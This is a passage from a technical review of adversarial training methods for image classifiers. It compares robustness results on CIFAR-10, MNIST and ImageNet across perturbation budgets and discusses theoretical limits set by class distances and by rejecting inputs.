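| 8/255 | 50.20% | 47.18% | 46.17% | 46.09% |
| 12/255 | 38.78% | 31.49% | 33.84% | 33.64% |
| 16/255 | 30.01% | 18.91% | 22.99% | 22.73% |
| 24/255 | 16.66% | 4.77% | 7.19% | 7.01% |
| 32/255 | 9.07% | 0.81% | 1.57% | 1.54% |

At 16/255, MMA-32 is seven points more accurate than PGD-16 under white-box attacks alone, but four points less accurate when transfer attacks are included. White-box attacks alone overstate MMA-32's accuracy by more as the perturbation size grows, up to about 20/255, so the decline looks gentler than it is. A second MMA-32 run scored 25.74% under white-box attacks at 16/255, four points less than the first, but the two runs were within a point of each other once transfer attacks were included. The white-box scores therefore seem to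 depend partly on how well the PGD attack works on each network.

Ding and colleagues doubt that misleading gradients are the cause. They ran SPSA, an attack that doesn't use the network's gradients, on 100 test images and found no adversarial example that PGD had missed. But they ran it only at 8/255, where transfer attacks lower the accuracy by 3 points. Misleading gradients could still be the cause at 16/255, where transfer attacks lower it by 11 points.

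Xu and colleagues later retested MMA training with AutoAttack, an ensemble of attacks built by Croce and Hein. It consists of two improved versions of PGD; FAB, which looks for the nearest boundary point; and Square Attack, which needs no gradients. Xu and colleagues used the same architecture for every method and chose the settings that worked best at 8/255. DyART, in the last row, is their own method.

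| Method | Clean | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard adversarial training | 85.65% | 53.20% | 32.94% | 16.12% |
| TRADES | 82.92% | 54.28% | 36.65% | 21.59% |
| MMA | 83.22% | 44.02% | 26.45% | 13.78% |
| DyART | 85.55% | 54.69% | 35.74% | 20.79% |

MMA training now does worse than standard adversarial training at every size. Its robust accuracy doesn't fall noticeably more slowly either. When the attack doubles from 8/255 to 16/255, it keeps 31% of that accuracy, compared with 30% for standard adversarial training. Part of the reversal comes from a stronger baseline. Xu and colleagues used a larger network, averaged the weights over the course of training and stopped early, and standard adversarial training gained almost 7 points at 8/255 compared with PGD-8. MMA training didn't gain from these changes. I would trust its advantage past 8/255 only if someone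 reproduced it in a similar setup.

### Controlling the boundary directly

DyART, short for Dynamics-Aware Robust Training, grew out of measurements of how a single training step moves the boundary. Xu and colleagues define the boundary's speed relative to an image as the rate at which that image's margin changes. With φ for the correct class's lead over the strongest wrong class, and x̂ for the nearest boundary point, the speed is

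$$s=\frac{1}{\|\nabla_x\varphi(\hat x,\theta)\|_q}\;\nabla_\theta\varphi(\hat x,\theta)\cdot\theta'(t)$$

where θ′(t) is the rate at which training changes the weights, and q is 1 for ℓ∞ perturbations and 2 for ℓ2 perturbations. A negative speed means that the boundary is moving towards the image.

They took one step of standard adversarial training at 8/255 on a batch of CIFAR-10 images, once from an undefended network and once from a partly robust one. Among the correctly classified images with margins below 8/255, about 29% had a negative speed in both cases, even though the step was computed on those images. This is direct evidence that a step that lowers the average loss can still shrink margins that are already too small, which the theory of fixed budgets only allows for.

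DyART adds a cost for each margin R to the ordinary loss:

$$h(R)=\begin{cases}\tfrac1\alpha\exp(-\alpha R) & R<r_0\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The method's penalty rises faster as the margin shrinks, so it prioritizes small margins. Unlike MMA training, it keeps the factor that converts a change in loss into a change in margin. Starting from the undefended network, it cut the share of images with negative speeds, among those with margins below 4/255, from 29.2% to 15.3%.

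DyART only weakly prioritizes small margins with the settings used on CIFAR-10, α = 3 and r₀ = 16/255. The weight on a margin R is exp(−αR), which falls only from 1 at a margin of zero to 0.83 at the threshold r₀. DyART's lead over MMA training therefore probably comes more from the correct conversion factor, or from other differences between the methods, than from this priority.

Like d_max, r₀ is a threshold beyond which training does not reward a larger margin. Xu and colleagues tested only up to that threshold, 16/255, so their results can't show whether accuracy drops just past it. On Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset with more classes, they set the threshold at 32/255 but again tested only up to 16/255. At 12/255 and 16/255, DyART is slightly more accurate than TRADES on Tiny-ImageNet but slightly less accurate on CIFAR-10, where its accuracy falls at least as fast as that of TRADES.

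### Other rules for setting the budget

*Instance adaptive adversarial training* (Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman, 2019) sets each image's budget by trial and error. After a warm-up at 8/255, the program attacks each CIFAR-10 image at slightly more than its current budget. It raises the budget if the network still classifies the image correctly, and lowers the budget if the network fails even at the current one. A budget changes by at most 0.19/255 per epoch, and the average settles at around 11/255. Images with small budgets often look ambiguous to people as well.

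For a ResNet-18, this raised clean accuracy from 83.20% to 87.26% and lowered robust accuracy at 8/255 from 42.36% to 41.16%. Balaji and colleagues also varied the test budget and found that their model was more accurate against the larger attacks than models trained at fixed budgets of 2/255 and 8/255. A model trained at a fixed 11/255 would have been a fairer comparison, since their model's average training budget was about 11/255. The method sets no upper limit on CIFAR-10 budgets, so there is no single size beyond which to look for a drop.

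Their ImageNet results show what separate budgets can cost. These are for a ResNet-50, under attacks that try to make the network choose one randomly picked wrong class, which is harder than causing any mistake at all:

| Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed budget of 16/255 | 50.99% | 50.89% | 49.11% | 44.71% | 35.82% |
| Separate budgets | 62.71% | 61.52% | 54.63% | 39.90% | 22.72% |

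The model with separate budgets starts with accuracy 12 points higher than the other model's, but is 13 points lower at 16/255, the largest perturbation tested. It loses 40 points over that range, while the other loses 15.

Separate budgets may also help by limiting overfitting. *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) finds that MMA training does this by giving hard training images smaller budgets, which keeps the network from fitting them.

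*CAT* (Cheng, Lei and colleagues, 2020) starts each image's budget at zero and raises it whenever an attack fails, up to a cap of 8/255. It also softens the labels, so the network has to be less certain of the correct class as an image's budget grows. At the cap, 31% of the label's weight goes to a random mixture of classes. The paper tests perturbations up to 0.07 (about 18/255), more than twice the cap, and describes the accuracy curve as quite flat at the larger sizes.

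The flat stretch of the curve more likely reflects failed attacks than large margins. One version of the model has 73.38% accuracy at 8/255 under PGD but 61.88% under an attack with a different loss, so PGD missed many adversarial examples. Cheng and colleagues observe that softened labels tend to help more against PGD than against the other attack. Their transfer attacks came only from undefended networks, and such attacks are weak: a standard adversarially trained network keeps 85.84% accuracy under them. In a separate comparison, they found that individual budgets without softened labels didn't significantly improve robust accuracy over standard adversarial training.

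The exact budgets seem to matter little in MMAT as well. To save time, Liang and colleagues sort correctly classified images by the network's highest class score instead of the margin. They divide the images into three groups, with budgets of 5/255, 10/255 and 15/255. Changing the smallest budget from 3/255 to 7/255 raised accuracy under PGD only from 55.16% to 55.69%. They tested only at 8/255, well below the largest budget.

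Later work has mostly changed how the budget is chosen. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) weights each budget by an estimate of how vulnerable the image is, and reports robustness at several perturbation sizes. *Adversarial Training in Low-Label Regimes with Margin-Based Interpolation* (2024) argues against the adversarial examples used in MMA training and CAT because they merely cross the boundary. Its method uses examples that cross by a wider, controlled amount, so that the network also learns from features that a stronger attack would exploit. Some of these examples are perturbed by more than 8/255.

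*Does simple trump complex?* (2025) returns to maximizing margins directly and compares two losses designed for this. It still requires choosing a size, the minimum margin that training should maintain. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) varies each image's budget around a base of 8/255 according to the network's confidence on that image relative to the others, and also adjusts the labels. Confidence is a poor substitute for distance to the decision boundary, because a network can assign high confidence to an image close to the boundary, as undefended networks usually do.

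## Larger training budgets and the limit set by the data

The obvious remedy for a drop in accuracy just past the training budget is to train with a larger budget, which is simpler than giving each image its own. Every increase lowers clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, but on MNIST the loss is almost zero once training gets past an early obstacle.

### MNIST: training above 0.3

When Sharma and Chen retrained Mądry's network at ℓ∞ budgets from 0.1 to 1.0, training worked up to 0.3 and failed at every larger budget. At 0.4, the network's accuracy was 11.35% on both clean and attacked images. Of the 10,000 test images, 1,135 are ones, so the network had evidently learned to label every image "1". Sharma and Chen found the failure understandable because perturbations larger than 0.3 are clearly visible.

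Visibility can't be the reason at 0.4, because Ding and colleagues did train a network at that budget with ordinary PGD. Their attempt at 0.45 ended in the same constant answer. They then tried PGDLS (PGD with Linear Scaling), the variant whose budget grows linearly from zero over the first 50 epochs. These are the robust accuracies, in percent:

| Model | Clean | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
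| PGD-0.3 | 98.96 | 91.76 | 0.22 |
| PGD-0.4 | 96.64 | 86.49 | 77.47 |
| PGD-0.45 | 11.35 | 11.35 | 11.35 |
| PGDLS-0.3 | 99.10 | 90.09 | 0.00 |
| PGDLS-0.4 | 98.98 | 93.01 | 78.96 |
| PGDLS-0.45 | 98.89 | 93.29 | 87.28 |

PGDLS-0.45 is slightly more accurate than the MMA model at a perturbation size of 0.4. Compared with PGDLS-0.3, it loses only 0.2 points on clean images and gains 3 points at 0.3. PGDLS-0.3's accuracy falls to zero at 0.4, so the schedule alone doesn't extend margins beyond the training budget.

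The accuracies at perturbation size 0.4 are less certain than those at smaller sizes. PGDLS-0.4 scored 89.89% at this size under attacks that used its own gradients, but transfer attacks from other models lowered this by 11 points. Transfer attacks lowered the accuracy of PGDLS-0.45 by only 3 points, though a better attack might lower it further.

### Why a gradual increase helps

Ding and colleagues designed the schedule around their theorem, which guarantees progress on an image's margin only if the budget doesn't exceed that margin. The logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−s(m − ε))), suggests how training can go wrong when it does. Early in training, margins are small. Suppose the margin m is 0.1:

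| Steepness s | Loss at ε = 0.4 | Loss at ε = 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 3.05 | 0.47 |
| 20 | 6.00 | 0.31 |

With the full budget of 0.4, the easiest way to lower the loss is to make the score flatter. At s = 0, the network ignores its input, so the attack has no effect. Moving the boundary then doesn't change the loss, and any increase in s raises it, so training is stuck. With a budget of 0.05, a steeper score lowers the loss, and the network learns to tell the classes apart. As the budget grows, the margins can grow with it.

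For PGDLS-0.45, the budget rises by 0.009 per epoch, so more than half of the MNIST run of about 91 epochs takes place below the final budget. This simple model doesn't explain why Ding and colleagues succeeded at 0.4 without a schedule when Sharma and Chen failed. Both used 40 attack steps, so success near the limit may depend on small differences in setup or on chance.

### CIFAR-10: the price of a larger budget

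On CIFAR-10, raising the training budget from 8/255 to 16/255 increases accuracy at 16/255 by 10 points but lowers accuracy on clean images by 16 points. PGD-20 gains less than two more points at 16/255 and loses another eight on clean images. PGD-24 fails, with about 10% accuracy at almost every test budget.

The schedule prevents this failure too, but the resulting models are not very useful:

| Model | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 | 24/255 | 32/255 |
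| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGDLS-8 | 85.63% | 46.19% | 12.22% | 1.48% | 0.21% |
| PGDLS-16 | 70.68% | 47.00% | 21.72% | 6.54% | 1.31% |
| PGDLS-24 | 58.36% | 41.13% | 23.76% | 9.66% | 3.11% |
| PGDLS-32 | 38.80% | 24.96% | 19.96% | 12.92% | 6.88% |

Raising the training budget from 24/255 to 32/255 lowers accuracy even at 16/255. PGDLS-32, the model trained at 32/255, classifies only 6.88% of images correctly at that perturbation size, while always giving the same answer would be correct on 10%. Its accuracy falls very gradually as the perturbation grows, dropping 13 percentage points by 4/255 and only 19 more between 4/255 and 32/255.

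Newer results follow the same pattern. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) reports results for a ResNet-18 trained with PGD at four budgets, with each model attacked at its own budget using AutoAttack. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) varies the budget for a method that needs less computation because it takes one attack step per image, and that adapts the step's length to the curvature of the loss. Its accuracies are for a 10-step PGD attack, apparently also at each model's own budget.

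| Budget | PGD, clean | PGD, AutoAttack | SORA, clean | SORA, 10-step PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4/255 | 89.04% | 68.03% | 87.85% | 66.86% |
| 8/255 | 81.19% | 48.35% | 79.90% | 48.64% |
| 12/255 | 73.35% | 34.81% | 72.18% | 37.32% |
| 16/255 | 67.69% | 24.48% | 67.66% | 27.12% |

In You and Lee's experiments, plain PGD training at 16/255 does about as well as it did for Ding and colleagues. Their method replaces the adversarial loss with an upper bound that is quadratic in how far the perturbation moves the class scores. This bound becomes looser as perturbations grow, and the method's gain over plain PGD training shrinks from 2.1 points at 4/255 to 0.7 at 16/255.

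In You and Lee's comparison, N-FGSM reaches 34.97% accuracy at 16/255, ten points more than PGD. Part of this lead may arise because N-FGSM adds random noise before its single attack step and doesn't clip the result to ε, so the network trains on perturbations larger than its nominal budget. The size of the lead is also doubtful, because Teymourian and colleagues measured only 29.23% for the same method under a normally weaker attack.

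Addepalli, Jain and Sriramanan (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, argue that simply extending existing methods to larger budgets is a mistake. Some large perturbations change what a person sees in the image, but ordinary adversarial training still trains the network to predict the original label for every perturbed image. Their method, Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training, is designed to match the network's predictions to those of a person (the "oracle"). They report better results than PGD training and TRADES at both 8/255 and 16/255.

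### Overfitting to one perturbation size

Larger budgets are especially hard for methods that take a single attack step. In experiments by Teymourian and colleagues, the robust accuracy of one such method, MultiGrad, fell from 43.33% with training at 8/255 to 36.65% at 12/255 and 0.00% at 16/255, while its clean accuracy at 16/255 was still about 75%. This failure of one-step training is called catastrophic overfitting.

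Teymourian and colleagues found that a network trained with one-step attacks can fit particular perturbation sizes. One CIFAR-10 network trained this way at 8/255 had an accuracy of 38.17% under a one-step attack at 3/255, 91.33% at 5/255 and 58.07% at 9/255. True robust accuracy can't rise with the test budget, so the peak at 5/255 shows only that the one-step attack failed there. Under PGD, the network's accuracy was below 0.2% at all three sizes. Larger training budgets moved the peak to larger perturbations.

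A network can therefore overfit to its training budget, but this doesn't explain the sharp drop in accuracy on MNIST, because networks trained with PGD withstand PGD at every size up to the budget. For CIFAR-10, Teymourian and colleagues also trained a network with 10-step PGD at 8/255, and its accuracy under PGD was 63.10% at 5/255, 45.94% at 9/255, 30.32% at 13/255 and 16.96% at 17/255. Accuracy fell by about four percentage points per 1/255, slightly less towards the end, and did not fall faster after 8/255.

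*Phase Transition from Clean Training to Adversarial Training* conjectures that adversarial training behaves as well as clean training while the training attack is weak, and that this ends abruptly at some attack strength. The paper confirms the conjecture for linear regression and tests it experimentally on deep networks. In Ding and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, clean accuracy falls by 4 to 9 points for each additional 4/255 of training budget up to 20/255. There is no obvious jump before training fails at 24/255, and the schedule removes that failure. A transition between models trained at different budgets also wouldn't explain why a single finished model loses accuracy abruptly as the test budget grows.

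### The grey-image limit

Some limits on robustness hold for every classifier, however it was trained. An ℓ∞ attack of size ε can reduce the contrast between a black pixel and a white one from 1 to 1 − 2ε, which is 0.4 at ε = 0.3, 0.2 at ε = 0.4 and 0.1 at ε = 0.45. At ε = 0.5 the attack can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so robust accuracy can't exceed the share of the most common class, which is 11.35% on the MNIST test set.

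Sharma and Chen's networks trained at 0.5 and above therefore did about as well as any network could, so no training schedule would have helped. The failure at 0.4 looked the same, but poor optimization caused it.

Like the MMA model, PGDLS-0.45 must lose most of its accuracy between perturbation sizes of 0.4 and 0.5. The accuracy of models trained at smaller budgets collapses at smaller perturbations, so training determines where the drop occurs, up to a limit just below 0.5.

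### Distances between classes

The grey-image limit is a special case of a more general rule. If two images x and x′ belong to different classes, their margins can't add up to more than the distance between them:

$$d_\theta(x,y)+d_\theta(x',y')\le\|x-x'\|$$

If a classifier correctly labels two images from different classes, their margins (how far each image can be perturbed in any direction without its label changing) cannot add up to more than the distance between the images. Otherwise some point on the straight line between them would lie within both margins, and the classifier would have to give it both labels. For example, two images that are 2 apart can have margins of 1 and 1, or 0.5 and 1.5, but not 1.2 and 1.2. The largest budget at which a classifier can be robust on every image is therefore half the smallest distance between images of different classes.

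Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones, in *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training*, propose a different bound, R*. For each training image, they take the nearest images of another class, as many as the image has pixel values, and find the weighted average of them that lies closest to it. R* is the smallest such distance in the dataset. In the ℓ2 norm, they computed:

| Dataset | Half the smallest class distance | R* |
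| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 1.199 | 1.654 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.799 | 0.906 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.375 | 0.578 |

A two-dimensional example shows what R* measures. One image is at (0, 0.5), and two images of another class are at (−2, 0) and (2, 0). Both images of that class are 2.06 away from the first, so a margin of 1.03 is possible for all three. But their average, (0, 0), is only 0.5 away from the first image, so a straight boundary cannot give that image a margin of 0.6. The boundary must bend and pass between the other two.

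R* is therefore where boundaries need to become more complex, and it limits the budget only if the averages shouldn't have the first image's label. Kienitz and colleagues found that the closest averages on CIFAR-10 are mostly blurred pictures without a recognizable object. They argue that training beyond R* forces the network to give such pictures a definite label, which amounts to adding wrong labels to the data, and they conclude that R* is the largest feasible budget.

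This limit is too strict in practice. On CIFAR-10, only 132 of 450,000 combinations of an image and another class have an average closer than half the smallest class distance, and adding those 132 averages to the training set had no measurable effect on test accuracy. Ding and colleagues trained a model at an ℓ2 budget of 1.0, well above R*. At that perturbation size, its accuracy was 46.08%, compared with 33.21% for a model trained at 0.5.

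Kienitz and colleagues also found 26,608 averages that were closer to their original image than half the distance from that image to the nearest image of the other class. When they added these averages to the training data with the original image's label, accuracy on clean test images fell, while accuracy on images with Gaussian noise rose from 52.1% to 60.0%. This resembles the trade-off seen with larger budgets on CIFAR-10. But the experiment didn't vary the budget of adversarial training, so it doesn't show that anything changes at R*.

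The two ℓ2 bounds explain little of the sharp drop in ℓ∞ accuracy on MNIST. Changing 31 pixels by 0.3 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length above 1.654, yet PGD-0.3 withstands attacks that change all 784 pixels by that amount. A perturbation's length matters only if the perturbation points towards the other class, and an ℓ∞ attack can't concentrate its whole length on the few pixels that would turn one digit into another.

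### What a nearest-neighbour classifier achieves

Hagai and Weiss (2024), in *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier*, show that a simple method, the nearest-neighbour classifier, reaches the half-distance limit on its training images. It gives each input the label of the closest training image. Suppose the nearest image of another class is at distance D from a training image x. A perturbation of length r leaves the input at distance r from x and at least D − r from every training image of another class. If r is less than D/2, the closest training image still has the right label. The classifier is thus robust on the whole training set to every ℓ2 perturbation smaller than d₀/2, where d₀ is the smallest distance between training images of different classes.

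The guarantee extends to other norms but becomes weaker. An ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε on N pixel values has an ℓ2 length of at most ε√N, so the guarantee holds when ε is below d₀/(2√N). With the class distances that Kienitz and colleagues measured, this limit is about 6.3/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.04 on MNIST. Adversarially trained networks withstand much larger perturbations than this on MNIST.

Hagai and Weiss compared this classifier with TRADES on all 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. They tuned TRADES separately for each pair and tested both methods with ℓ∞ attacks of size 8/255 and ℓ2 attacks of size 1.74, the largest ℓ2 norm an ℓ∞ perturbation of size 8/255 can have.

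| Average over 45 pairs | Nearest neighbour | TRADES, tuned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean, test images | 75.11% | 92.71% |
| ℓ∞, training images | 100.0% | 74.64% |
| ℓ∞, test images | 58.76% | 73.36% |
| ℓ2, training images | 100.0% | 29.31% |
| ℓ2, test images | 52.96% | 27.87% |

The 100% at an ℓ2 size of 1.74 is probably rounded, because the two closest CIFAR-10 images of different classes are 2.751 apart and so can't both have margins above 1.375.

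The ℓ2 attack on TRADES is much stronger than the ℓ∞ attack it was trained on, though Hagai and Weiss describe the perturbations as only slightly different. The ℓ2 attacker can make every change the ℓ∞ attacker can, and can also concentrate the whole length of the perturbation on a few pixels. This extra strength partly explains the low ℓ2 scores for TRADES.

Some of their MNIST results can't be right, such as the 85.42% test accuracy listed for the nearest-neighbour classifier at an ℓ2 perturbation size of 8.4. Two typical MNIST images of different digits are about 10 apart, so an attacker with that budget could move either one to the midpoint. If this holds for every pair of images from two classes, no classifier can be robust on images of both, and its accuracy on them can't exceed about 50%.

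The CIFAR-10 comparison still shows that class distances don't prevent a classifier from withstanding 8/255 on practically every training image, so they can't be why adversarially trained networks leave so many training images with margins near zero. However, the nearest-neighbour classifier gets its robustness by memorizing the training set, and on test images it is far less accurate than TRADES at 8/255. Hagai and Weiss prove that its robustness carries over to test images as the number of training images goes to infinity, but CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are far too few. The steady decline in accuracy on CIFAR-10 seems to come mainly from the difficulty of finding a robust rule that works on new images.

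The nearest-neighbour classifier has no training budget, so its margins are not tied to a chosen ε. On training images, its accuracy under attack stays at 100% up to half the smallest distance between images of different classes. It then falls as the perturbation size reaches half the distance between more and more images and their nearest neighbours from another class. The data alone can therefore produce a flat stretch followed by a decline, but the position of that pattern does not depend on the training budget other methods use.

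### Rejecting larger perturbations

All of these limits assume that the classifier must name a class for every input. Declining would be more sensible for a grey square or a blurred average of several photographs, but many networks don't indicate when they should decline. Kienitz and colleagues tested thirteen robust models on their 132 CIFAR-10 averages, and most were less confident about them than ordinarily trained versions of the same networks. But an MMA-trained model still gave the original image's label to 93% of the averages, with a mean confidence of 97.9%.

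Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, train a network to become less confident as it moves away from the data. The attack searches within the budget for the perturbation that gives a wrong class the highest probability. The network then trains towards a mixture of the correct label, with weight λ, and equal probabilities for all classes, with weight 1 − λ, where

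$$\lambda=\Big(1-\min\big(1,\tfrac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\varepsilon}\big)\Big)^{\rho}$$

With ρ = 10 and a budget of 0.3, a perturbation of 0.03 gives λ = 0.35, so with ten classes the target probability for the correct class is about 41%. The target distribution is almost uniform at 0.15 and exactly uniform at 0.3. After training, the user sets a confidence threshold that accepts nearly all correctly classified clean images, and the model rejects any input with confidence below it. An attack succeeds only if the model accepts the altered image and misclassifies it.

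Standard adversarial training teaches a network to make confident predictions for perturbations up to size ε and doesn't constrain its predictions for larger ones. Confidence-calibrated adversarial training instead trains the network to have low confidence at ε, in the hope that its confidence stays low for larger perturbations. Stutz and colleagues reported that this improved robustness to perturbations larger than the training budget and to attacks in other norms. The training loss doesn't guarantee this robustness, because it still includes no perturbation larger than ε.

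The method also changes what accuracy means, because the model can reject inputs. Without that option it would do badly, since a tiny perturbation can change a nearly uniform prediction. Testing the model requires an attack that searches for confident mistakes, because ordinary PGD may stop at a wrong answer that the model would reject.

Allowing a classifier to reject inputs relaxes the half-distance limit. If two images of different classes are 2 apart, an ordinary classifier can't give both a margin above 1. A classifier that accepts only inputs very close to one of them can reject almost everything in between, so an attacker has to cover nearly the full distance of 2 to cause an accepted mistake. On MNIST, such a model could in principle reject the grey square at 0.5 instead of assigning it a class.

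Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that letting a model reject inputs can at most double the perturbation size at which it reaches a given accuracy. A model that is robust up to ε with rejection can be turned into a classifier that is robust up to ε/2 without it. Given an input that an attacker has moved by at most ε/2, the classifier searches all points within ε/2 of that input for one the model accepts, and uses its label. The original image is among those points, and all the others are within ε of it, so any accepted point has the correct label. The search is far too slow to run in practice, but the bound can be used to check published results. If a model with rejection kept 80% accuracy at 16/255 on CIFAR-10, a classifier without rejection could reach 80% at 8/255, which is more than the 75.28% of the most robust RobustBench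 model in Bunzel's comparison.
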